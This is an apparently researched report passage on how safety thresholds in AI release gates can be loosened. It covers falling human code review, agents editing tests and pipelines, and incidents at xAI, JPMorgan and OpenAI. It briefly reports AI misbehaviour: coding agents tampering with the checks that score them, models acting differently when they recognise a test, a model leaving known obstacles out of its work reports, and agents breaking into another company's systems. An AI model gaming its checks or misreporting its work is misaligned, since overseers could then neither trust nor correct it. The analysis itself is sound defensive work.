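Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review than others. The decline in human review therefore probably affected human-written changes too.

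If a gate has no detective check and a reviewer has a 40% chance of objecting, the earlier formula implies that a fall in review coverage from 89% to 68% would lower the chance of catching a loosened limit from about 36% to 27%. If objections also fell in proportion to written comments, the chance would be about 19%. These are rough illustrations, since the company's figures cover all its repositories. A code-owner rule could keep human review of gate files at 100% while coverage fell elsewhere, but the owners might still have twice as much to read. Automated reviews wouldn't replace the missing human reviews under SLSA, which counts only humans as trusted persons.

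The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects. It would be especially poor at detecting a threshold that had been wrongly loosened, because people reverse changes that get in their way, and a looser limit makes their work easier.

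These data come from one company, which encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending for the tools, so they may not be typical. Developers also chose when to start using the tools. In the paper's main estimate, AI increased each developer's output by about 46%, and the rest of the doubling may reflect other changes across the company. Reviewers still had to handle the full increase.

Results from public repositories are more mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, and compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave none. The share of other pull requests reviewed by people stayed at about 80%. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but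 the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of them with automated tools, down from about 50% in early 2024.

By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the rest. Meanwhile, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. The two changes nearly cancel out, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. The flat number of commented reviews at He's company fits this pattern. However, comments are an imperfect measure of attention, and cleaner or wordier code would also lower the rate.

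Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers in that study found AI review helpful, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. Some companies have stopped having people review code. The paper quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

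A company that follows such a rule could still make an exception for its release gate. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and monitor which code people no longer read. For a gate, the figure to watch is the share of threshold and evaluation changes that a qualified person reviewed, because a problem in a dozen pull requests might not show up in a company-wide average.

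Bodkin and colleagues propose going further by auditing what people understand. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. For the move to 5%, the auditor could ask the engineer and the approver what the evaluation measures and why 5% is the right limit. Their answers would test their understanding, which a review doesn't record. The audits are only a proposal, and a team under deadline pressure would have strong reasons to resist them.

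### Agents' edits to tests and pipelines

AI agents also write and change the tests that check their code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests with traces of an AI agent and 95,759 without, from 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, pull requests with agent traces added tests more often. Their odds of modifying existing tests were 24% to 30% lower, and of deleting tests 23% to 49% lower.

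This is mildly reassuring, because loosening a check usually means editing or deleting something that already exists. But the study can't show whether agents weaken the tests they do edit. It counts a rewritten assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, as one removal and one addition, whether the new version is stricter or looser. An edit that changed a gate test's expected decision for a score of 3% from "block" to "pass" would look the same in these data as a sound correction. The sample also includes only merged pull requests, so it omits any weakened tests that reviewers rejected.

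Agents may also fail to update a check that needs changing. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the updated behavior. A release gate could go out of date in the same way. If a team replaces its 500 harmful requests with easier ones, the old 2% limit becomes too loose, but every candidate passes, so nothing prompts the agent to revise the limit.

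*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that agents' tests often changed over several commits in the pull requests it examined, so the setting that cancels outdated approvals is particularly useful for agents' work.

In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that only about 1.1% of file changes by five AI agents were edits to pipeline files (7,817 of 711,923). The share of pull requests that included such an edit was larger, about 7% (2,383), because one pull request can change many files. People merged 68% of these pull requests, compared with 72% of the others, so reviewers may have been slightly more cautious about them. The data come from popular public repositories, and private companies may have different rules.

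Ghaleb concludes that agents' pipeline edits are as reliable as their other code, because automated runs succeeded about 75% of the time for both. For a release gate, a successful run is poor evidence of a good edit, because removing a safety evaluation leaves the pipeline with one less way to fail and could raise the success rate. A reviewer would need to know which evaluations ran before and after the edit.

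Direct evidence also shows that agents sometimes tamper with the checks that score them. Researchers treat this as a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, measured several kinds of reward hacking and found them far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine problems were ambiguous. Benchmark rates don't carry over to a company's repositories, but a request to "fix the failing release check" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the agent should improve the model or change the check.

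*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counted any edit to the test files during a run as reward hacking, even if the agent's solution was correct, and checked every run for such edits automatically. A company could similarly flag every agent edit to its gate's thresholds, evaluations or pipeline for a qualified person to review.

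## Cases of relaxed limits and unreviewed changes

Accounts of individual incidents can show how a bad change got through and who eventually found it, which review statistics covering thousands of changes can't. This section describes three incidents, involving a chatbot's instructions, a bank's risk model, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. None involved a numerical threshold in a model-release gate, but each tested a control that a gate also depends on.

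### xAI's Grok, February and May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Editing the prompt requires no retraining. Like a threshold, it is a short piece of text that one person can change with large effects.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the social network X. A setting that displays the model's reasoning revealed an instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. On February 23, Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, wrote that an employee who used to work at OpenAI had "pushed the change without asking" and that xAI had since reverted it (Reason, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), xAI reverted the change once users reported it.

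It is less clear which control failed. Babuschkin wished that the employee had asked for confirmation, and a former xAI engineer, quoted by VentureBeat, asked in public whether people could change the prompt without review. But eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change. If so, xAI had a review step, and the reviewers let through a sentence that named the company's owner. In the earlier formula, a missing review step is a failure of *b*, the chance that the company enforces review, and a missed change is a failure of *r*, the chance that a reviewer objects. The remedies differ, since stricter branch settings would not have stopped reviewers from approving the sentence.

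xAI's public explanation in February was mostly about the employee, who according to Babuschkin had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, the company described the edit as one that nobody had approved.

Another unreviewed change to Grok's prompt came eighty days after Babuschkin's posts. On Wednesday, May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and kept doing so for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users noticed the same day, and xAI published its explanation on Thursday night. The company's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, said the unauthorized change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that Wednesday. This time xAI said explicitly that someone had circumvented its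 existing code review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

xAI then promised to change the process. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, in the words quoted by IT-Online, the public could "give feedback to every prompt change". A later article in The Decoder (2025) confirms that the prompts went up.

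The first promise is a preventive control, and the second is a detective control. Publishing a prompt, like publishing a threshold file, helps only if the published version is the one in use.

Neither measure determines what the prompt should contain. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July that xAI had changed the instructions so that Grok would assume media viewpoints were biased. Users complained about that change too, but this time xAI didn't blame a rogue employee as it had for the February edit. Both edits were instructions to discount certain sources.

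Grok's users were a fast detective control because the faults were in plain view. Users would be a poor detective control for a release gate. Suppose one in every 10,000 requests to a chatbot is the kind of harmful request the gate tests for. A model that helps with 2% of those requests gives 2 harmful answers per million requests overall, and the candidate from the running example, which helps with 3.4%, gives 3.4. Nobody would notice that difference by using the product, and the people who received the extra answers would mostly have wanted them.

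### JPMorgan's risk model, January 2012

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. In 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 25 interviews, and quotes at length from the report of the bank's own task force. Public records rarely show in such detail how people worked around a limit, although several of the London staff declined to be interviewed.

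The limit applied to value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. At the 95% level the bank used, losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in twenty. The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million.

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | The bank's VaR reaches $123 million, and the CIO's $88 million |
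| January 16–19 | Both exceed their limits |
| January 23 | The chief executive and the chief risk officer raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month |
| January 30 | The bank approves a new VaR model for the CIO, which cuts its reported VaR for January 27 from $132 million to $66 million |
| April 6 | Newspapers report the CIO's trades |
| May 10 | The bank revokes the new model and returns to the old one |

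The temporary rise to $140 million was made openly, with an expiry date and a written reason. It would have met a two-person rule, since the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, each replied "I approve" to the request. Dimon told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. Those managers had justified the rise by saying they expected the new model to end the problem within days.

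The CIO's own staff had developed that model. They considered the old one too conservative, and the bank said the new one would also help it comply with new international capital rules. But they also wanted lower risk figures. In December, the CIO's head of credit trading had proposed cutting a measure of the bank's risky assets by $13 billion, more than half of it through model changes. In January, while the limit was in breach, he told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on" the people reviewing it. The bank's task force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

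The Model Review Group, a separate team, had to approve every VaR model. It noticed that staff ran the calculation by hand on spreadsheets, called this "error prone", and asked for a plan to automate it, but approved the model without waiting. Nobody followed up, and the CIO never did the work. The bank also skipped its usual step of running the old and new models side by side for several months. After approval, the man who had built the model also operated it, and people kept changing its formulas and code with too few controls. He had also included a component that the reviewers had never tested. Treasury & Risk (2013) describes a formula error that lowered the reported VaR. The task force thought the error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility.

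The closest equivalent for a release gate is a new scoring rule that halves every candidate's score while the limit stays the same. Someone at JPMorgan recommended lowering the CIO's limit from $95 million to $70 million when the bank introduced the new model, but the bank did not change it. The head of the CIO told the Senate subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once", and the bank said it was already reviewing all of the office's limits.

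Even the recommended limit would have been much looser than the old one, based on a rough conversion from the subcommittee's figures for two dates. The old model's VaR was twice the new model's on January 27 and 2.8 times the new model's on April 6 ($192 million against $68 million).

| Limit under the new model | Same limit on the old scale, January 27 | Same limit on the old scale, April 6 |
|---|---|---|
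| $95 million (kept) | $190 million | $268 million |
| $70 million (recommended) | $140 million | $198 million |
| $47.5 million | $95 million | $134 million |

If the old model was right, the bank would have had to halve the limit in January and tighten it further by April to stay as strict as before. If the old model overstated risk, some loosening was fair, but the bank needed to run the old and new models side by side to find out how much.

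A comparison with a register of approved limits would have found nothing here, because the $95 million limit never changed and the bank had approved the new model. The test of invented scores described earlier might have exposed the problem if the bank had adapted it to run a fixed set of portfolios through the old and new models and see which ones switched from "over the limit" to "under". The CIO's actual portfolio would have switched on the first day. The developer said "wow" when the subcommittee's investigators told him that the reported risk had fallen by half.

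Many people knew about the change. Emails sent to Dimon predicted that it would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%. The bank copied its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), on routine notices about the new model, and the OCC asked no questions. By the end of March, the portfolio's face value had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion. Newspapers drew attention to the trades in April because the positions were big enough to move the market. The bank withdrew the model 101 days after approving it.

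Investors had even less chance to notice the model change. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank first gave the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million, then restated it as $129 million using the old model. A news story reposted by Better Markets quotes the bank's later argument to the US securities regulator that the law didn't require it to disclose a model change, because it had reversed the "interim change" before filing its quarterly report in May. Whatever its legal merits, this reasoning leaves temporary changes undisclosed, just as an audit that compares only a gate's first and last settings would miss any change reversed in between.

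It is unclear whether the old model would have prevented the loss. The OCC told the subcommittee that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk. The lead trader's own March presentation supports this, giving the need to reduce VaR as one reason he couldn't buy more in January. But the CIO's traders exceeded its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times between January and April, one of them by over 1,000%, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limit. I suspect a continuing VaR breach would have slowed the traders, because breaches of the bank-wide limit went straight to the chief executive, but a breach only triggered a warning, which people could choose to disregard. A release gate that blocks releases is harder to disregard, which also gives people more reason to change what it measures.

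JPMorgan Chase's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgment, execution and escalation poor. The OCC found that the bank had used several VaR models without proper internal review, and described its management of them as an unsafe and unsound practice. In January 2013 the bank agreed to formal orders from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and told investors that it had carried out or begun many of the required actions. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate breaches of risk limits and any new model that substantially lowers reported risk. A company could adopt the recommendation about new models almost as is for its release gate, by requiring an outside review whenever an edit to an evaluation moves an unchanged model's score by more than a set amount.

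### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

JPMorgan disabled a warning, whereas OpenAI's release process had no test for the fault that emerged in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI checked each candidate model in several ways. It ran the model on test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts spent time talking to the model, which staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, mostly about harm from malicious users, could block a launch. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. It was developing evaluations for faults such as hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception,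 but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

The April update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name flattery. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged it and the company had discussed the risk for some time.

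OpenAI had good numbers and a vague objection from testers, and it launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call", but that is easy to say in hindsight. Testers may well have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI gave no count of those. The count matters because an objection should probably stop a launch if testers object to only one in fifty candidates, but it carries little information if they object to half.

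The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see a problem. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. A company that gates only new models would miss a fault in the system prompt.

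On May 2, four days after the rollback began, OpenAI announced new release criteria. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests looked good. It was also adding evaluations for flattery and planned an optional early test phase for some releases.

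OpenAI made this change to its release gate openly, giving the date, the reason, the old rule and the new one, much as a good change ticket would. The change was also a tightening, which is easy to announce. If a company loosened a gate just as openly, colleagues and outsiders could at least dispute the decision. They have no such opportunity when an engineer changes a limit to 5% inside a library update.

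The new criteria are harder to audit than a numeric threshold, though. OpenAI did not publish a score at which flattery blocks a launch, or a rule for how many worried testers are enough to block one. If its managers gradually became more willing to overrule testers, comparing file hashes would not reveal it, because no file would change. An auditor would have to read the record of each launch decision to see whether testers had raised concerns, who overruled them and why. Those records exist only if the company requires people to write down their concerns before the decision.

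### Changes that nobody reports

These incidents are known only because somebody found the problem, so they can't show how many such changes exist or what share are detected. If an engineer moved a gate's limit to 5% two years ago and every later candidate passed without an obvious disaster, there would be no incident to report. People found the problem within hours for Grok in May, within days for GPT-4o, and after 101 days at JPMorgan. These delays are probably shorter than average because changes that are still hidden aren't counted.

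Companies also don't report the cases where change control works. When a reviewer rejects a pull request that would loosen a limit, the company has no reason to publish it.

| Outcome | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer rejects the change | 60 | 5 |
| Another check finds it before the release | 30 | 5 |
| Outsiders notice after the release, and the company explains | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody notices | 8 | 88 |

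Two hypothetical companies could each have two public incidents even if company A catches 90% of relaxed limits and unreviewed changes in time and company B catches 10%. Someone who studied only those incidents would conclude that both companies' controls failed every time.

Whether outsiders notice a failure depends on the kind of harm it causes. Grok's answers were bizarre, ChatGPT's flattery annoyed people, and JPMorgan lost billions. A slightly weaker safety standard produces no such obvious signs. If its trades had made money, JPMorgan's model might have stayed in use for years with the same formula error in its spreadsheet.

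The Senate subcommittee could demand emails and recorded phone calls, and used them to challenge the bank's version of events. For Grok and GPT-4o, most of what is public comes from the companies. OpenAI's account is detailed and admits a bad decision, but the company could publish it without an outside check. xAI's statements are short, and its head of engineering's February account of who did what deserves some caution because he was explaining an embarrassing edit about the company's owner.

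To estimate how many changes nobody noticed, a company needs a source that doesn't depend on someone noticing. Planting test changes is one way. Another is to borrow a method that biologists use to count animals they can't all see. Two people who don't confer each read the full history of the gate configuration and list the loosenings that they think lack evidence. Suppose an expert confirms that the first person found 6 real ones and the second found 5, with 3 on both lists. The second person found 3 of the first person's 6, or half, which suggests that the second person finds about half of all such changes. The total is then about

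6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Together the two readers found 8 different loosenings, so about 2 remain unfound. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It will also be too low if both readers miss the same kinds of change, such as a rewritten instruction for the judge model, and readers with the same training are likely to do so. But the method uses records the company already has, and the number of loosenings that earlier reviewers approved gives a first idea of how often review fails.

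## What AI companies and the law say about changing safety thresholds

The largest AI companies publish rules for changing their framework thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which they promise to act. If those rules also covered the limits in a gate's configuration, an engineer who moved a limit from 2% to 5% would break a public commitment that staff, auditors and regulators could hold the company to.

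### Who may amend a framework

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then decides whether to approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

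OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its framework in September 2025 and added a new kind of capability level in April 2026, but the framework does not appear to name anyone who must approve amendments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
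|---|---|---|---|
| Current framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who proposes or reviews a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named, it appears |
| Who approves it | Board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Nobody named, it appears |
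| What the company publishes | New text and a changelog | New text and a summary | New text and a summary |
| Rules for editing evaluation code, numerical limits or gate configuration | None | None, although staff set indicative thresholds in advance | None, it appears |

The last row matters most for a release gate. Google DeepMind, for example, applies safety measures before a model reaches the company's published levels, so staff must decide how much earlier to act. Someone could change that earlier threshold without amending the framework.

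Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to controlling the tests themselves, because it relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each framework threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair objection to involving the board, whose members could hardly judge new test questions every few weeks, but a weaker one to having a qualified person outside the release team approve each change.

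Under version 3.4, Anthropic presents its argument about a model's safety in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full text. They could catch a weak argument, but if they are told only that a model passed an evaluation, they would have to know the old limit to see that the model passed because of a new one. The company also promises to report "noteworthy" changes to the safety measures it has described, but it decides whether a new limit in a configuration file is noteworthy.

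Anthropic has described strict change control for other parts of its systems. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes non-binding security plans from October 2024. These plans call for several people to authorize access to model weights, mandatory review of production code, and a security team's review of infrastructure changes. They also mention SLSA. The plans aim to stop people from stealing or tampering with the company's systems, but the same controls would work for a threshold file.

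Version 3.4 of the policy does warn that models used inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence used to assess their successors, and it recommends restrictions and code review as likely defenses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists pull request reviews among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its models. An agent that raised a gate's limit so that its successor would pass would be an example of this threat. An engineer who raised the limit to meet a deadline would make the same change to the same file, so a review that catches one should catch the other.

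Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, including worrying behavior by employees, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". If the logs cover gate configuration and someone tells the AI systems what a suspicious threshold looks like, these searches could become a useful detective control.

Anthropic keeps a separate list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says in the policy that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves old goals with their original wording and target dates. Anyone can check, for instance, that a red-teaming goal (finding ways around the company's own safeguards) that Anthropic reported completing in October 2026 had a deadline of January 1, 2027. A similar rule for gates would forbid raising a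 limit merely because the current candidate had failed it. The part of the policy on framework thresholds contains no such rule.

### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic loosened a published standard shortly before having to meet it. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote about ASL-3, the level of protection it planned to apply to more dangerous models. ASL-3's security standard, which deals with the theft of model weights, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

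Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The main threat at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so protecting against them would not reduce the risk much.

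Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He objected mainly to how the company made the change. That seems right, because the timing would make the reasoning about insiders hard to trust even if it were sound. The public record contains the old text, the new text, the date and a reason, which is more than many change tickets contain. It doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on the day of the release. An auditor would ask about that, just as they would rerun a gate with the old limit.

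### Version 3.0 and the changes since

The February 2026 revision was much larger. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

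Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

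The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

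Both can be right, because an amendment rule controls how a company changes a commitment, and a company can follow the rule while removing the commitment. Similarly, two-person review of a gate would not stop two authorized people from agreeing on a 5% threshold, but it would record their names with the decision.

Anthropic issued four more versions in the 134 days after version 3.0, and three of them revised a framework threshold. The wording of a threshold can matter a great deal. For example, part of the threshold for automated AI research requires the rate of AI progress to double, which could mean double the past rate or double the rate researchers would have achieved without AI tools.

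Suppose progress on some index used to run at 10 points a year. Progress from other sources then slows to 5 points a year, and AI tools add another 5. Progress is twice what it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Version 3.4 requires a doubling by both comparisons, so this case does not meet the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a rapid acceleration, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. Anyone who read the old wording as a comparison with a world without AI tools would call this a loosening. Anthropic published its reasoning with the change, so both sides can debate it.

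### Lapses that Anthropic reported

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements.

| Requirement or expectation | What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models every three months | One round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
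| Test autonomy with the tasks named in the policy | Staff used different tasks without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Draw out a model's full abilities | Some evaluations left out basic techniques | Began to track such gaps |
| Leave a margin for models with six times the effective computing power | One domain's tests were not designed to establish it | Replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement |

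Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The change to the autonomy tasks most resembles an unapproved edit to a gate's evaluation list. The company believed the new tasks were a stronger test and that the old policy was ambiguous about whether it required an update. An engineer who replaced a test set might sincerely say the new one was stronger, but only a comparison of scores on both sets could confirm that.

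The missing techniques can change a score a great deal. One of them, best-of-N, gives the model several attempts and counts the best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A gate with a 10% limit would pass the model if it scored single attempts but block it if it scored the best of ten. Somebody could therefore change the gate's decision by editing the number of attempts, without touching the limit.

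In three of the four cases, Anthropic's response included changing the policy. Some of these changes were sensible, since a three-day delay that improves a test does no obvious harm. But if a company always responds to a lapse by rewriting the requirement, its requirements will eventually match whatever it does. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

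Anthropic has since added ways to find lapses. Employees can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. A colleague who noticed the 5% limit could report it, but would struggle to name the rule the engineer had broken, because the policy contains no procedure for changing a gate's limits. The outside reviewer would have the same problem.

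### OpenAI's rewriting of its framework

OpenAI had already revised its framework substantially in April 2025, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. The new version stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because, OpenAI argued, it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed out that the old version's highest level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Dropping a category from the framework is like deleting an evaluation from a release gate, because models no longer have to pass a test for that risk.

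The 2025 version also allows loosening in response to competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, subject to conditions. A gate's thresholds could then change for reasons unrelated to the test or the model, so the change ticket would need to record what the competitor released and who checked that the conditions were met.

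In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting the framework. It explained that much of the text dated from 2023 and that its models were approaching or crossing the levels described there, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI denied that it was only reacting to the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

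The practices announced so far are stricter and include more monitoring during development, earlier safeguards, and tougher conditions for scaling up the later stages of training. Constantin puts the extra compute for the new monitoring at about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the old rulebook as outdated by OpenAI's own admission.

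OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any large reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. By its own account, OpenAI was still working in late September on a framework to turn this into written rules. Until it finishes, an auditor testing a release has to establish which rules applied on the day of the release. Limits are also easier to change during a rewrite, because staff expect numbers to change. Keeping every existing limit in force until someone approves its replacement would prevent changes without approval.

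A limit can become looser even if nobody edits it. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses OpenAI's report on the model it released in November, which showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If such a model helps with 3.4% of harmful requests in ordinary use but only 1.5% in a recognizable test, it passes the old 2% limit, even with the file, approvals and hashes all in order.

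### The release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model fell short on staying within the scope of its tasks and telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

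OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the process around such decisions. A model moves from research in isolated environments to use by employees, and then to release. Staff evaluate the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions and the board committee "may" oversee them, wording that doesn't specify how often either body is involved.

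This is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release of a valuable model, but outsiders can learn little from it about the thresholds in OpenAI's code. People can hold a model back because they dislike what they see, regardless of the gate's result. Even if a numerical limit blocked the model, outsiders learn only that the limit was stricter than the model's score. In the running example, a candidate that scores 6% fails whether the limit is 2% or 5%, so someone who saw the company block it couldn't tell that the limit had moved.

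Staff also can't act on a bad result they don't see. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was in behavior people encounter when using the model, so they might have noticed it even if a loosened gate had reported a pass.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem. The new model may well be better than GPT-6.1 on this, and OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both, but outsiders can't check without a published limit and both models' scores.

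### What the law requires

Lawmakers have built on the companies' frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The legal duties therefore have much the same gap as the frameworks.

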